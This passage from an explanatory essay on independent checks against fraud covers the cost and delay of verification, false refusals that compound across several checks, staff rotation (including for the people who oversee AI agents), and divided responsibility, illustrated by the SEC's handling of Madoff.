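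Overconfidence is harder to fix because managers want to use the safety they have paid for. It would help if they based their decisions on measurements of how often all the checks miss the same problem, instead of on the number of checks.

### Delay, staff and divided responsibility

An independent check usually takes longer than a signature because the checker has to repeat the work. If a company makes 1,000 payments a month and confirming each by phone takes ten minutes, the calls take about 167 hours, roughly one person's full-time job. Confirming only the 50 largest would take a little over eight hours. A fraudster who learns the threshold can stay below it, so the company should also confirm a few smaller payments at random and limit the total paid out below the threshold.

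Independent checks also refuse more good requests. Suppose any one of five checks can stop a payment, and each wrongly stops 2% of good ones. Together they will stop 9.6% of good payments if their mistakes are independent, but only 2% if they all stop the same ones. Staff who face many false alarms will look for ways around the checks, so an organisation needs a quick way to correct wrong refusals without letting the requester overrule the checker.

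Rotating staff brings in newcomers who are less likely to defer to a colleague's old decisions, but who may not recognise that a transaction is unusual. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, to protect their attention, and adding deliberate pauses that make them think before approving. They also want organisations to preserve these people's practical skills, because someone who no longer does a task may lose the ability to notice when software does it badly. Preserving those skills means paying people to do some work that an agent could do faster.

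With several checkers, it can become unclear who is responsible for a failure. Each can say the problem was someone else's, and one checker among five may not feel able to stop a project. It helps to give each checker a specific question, such as whether the supplier exists or whether the goods arrived, and to record who answered it.

Checkers also have to compare their findings eventually. The SEC's two teams examining Madoff could not do this for a time, because neither knew about the other. Checkers can avoid that mistake and still stay independent by working apart until each has recorded a conclusion, then giving everything they found to one person with the authority to act on it.
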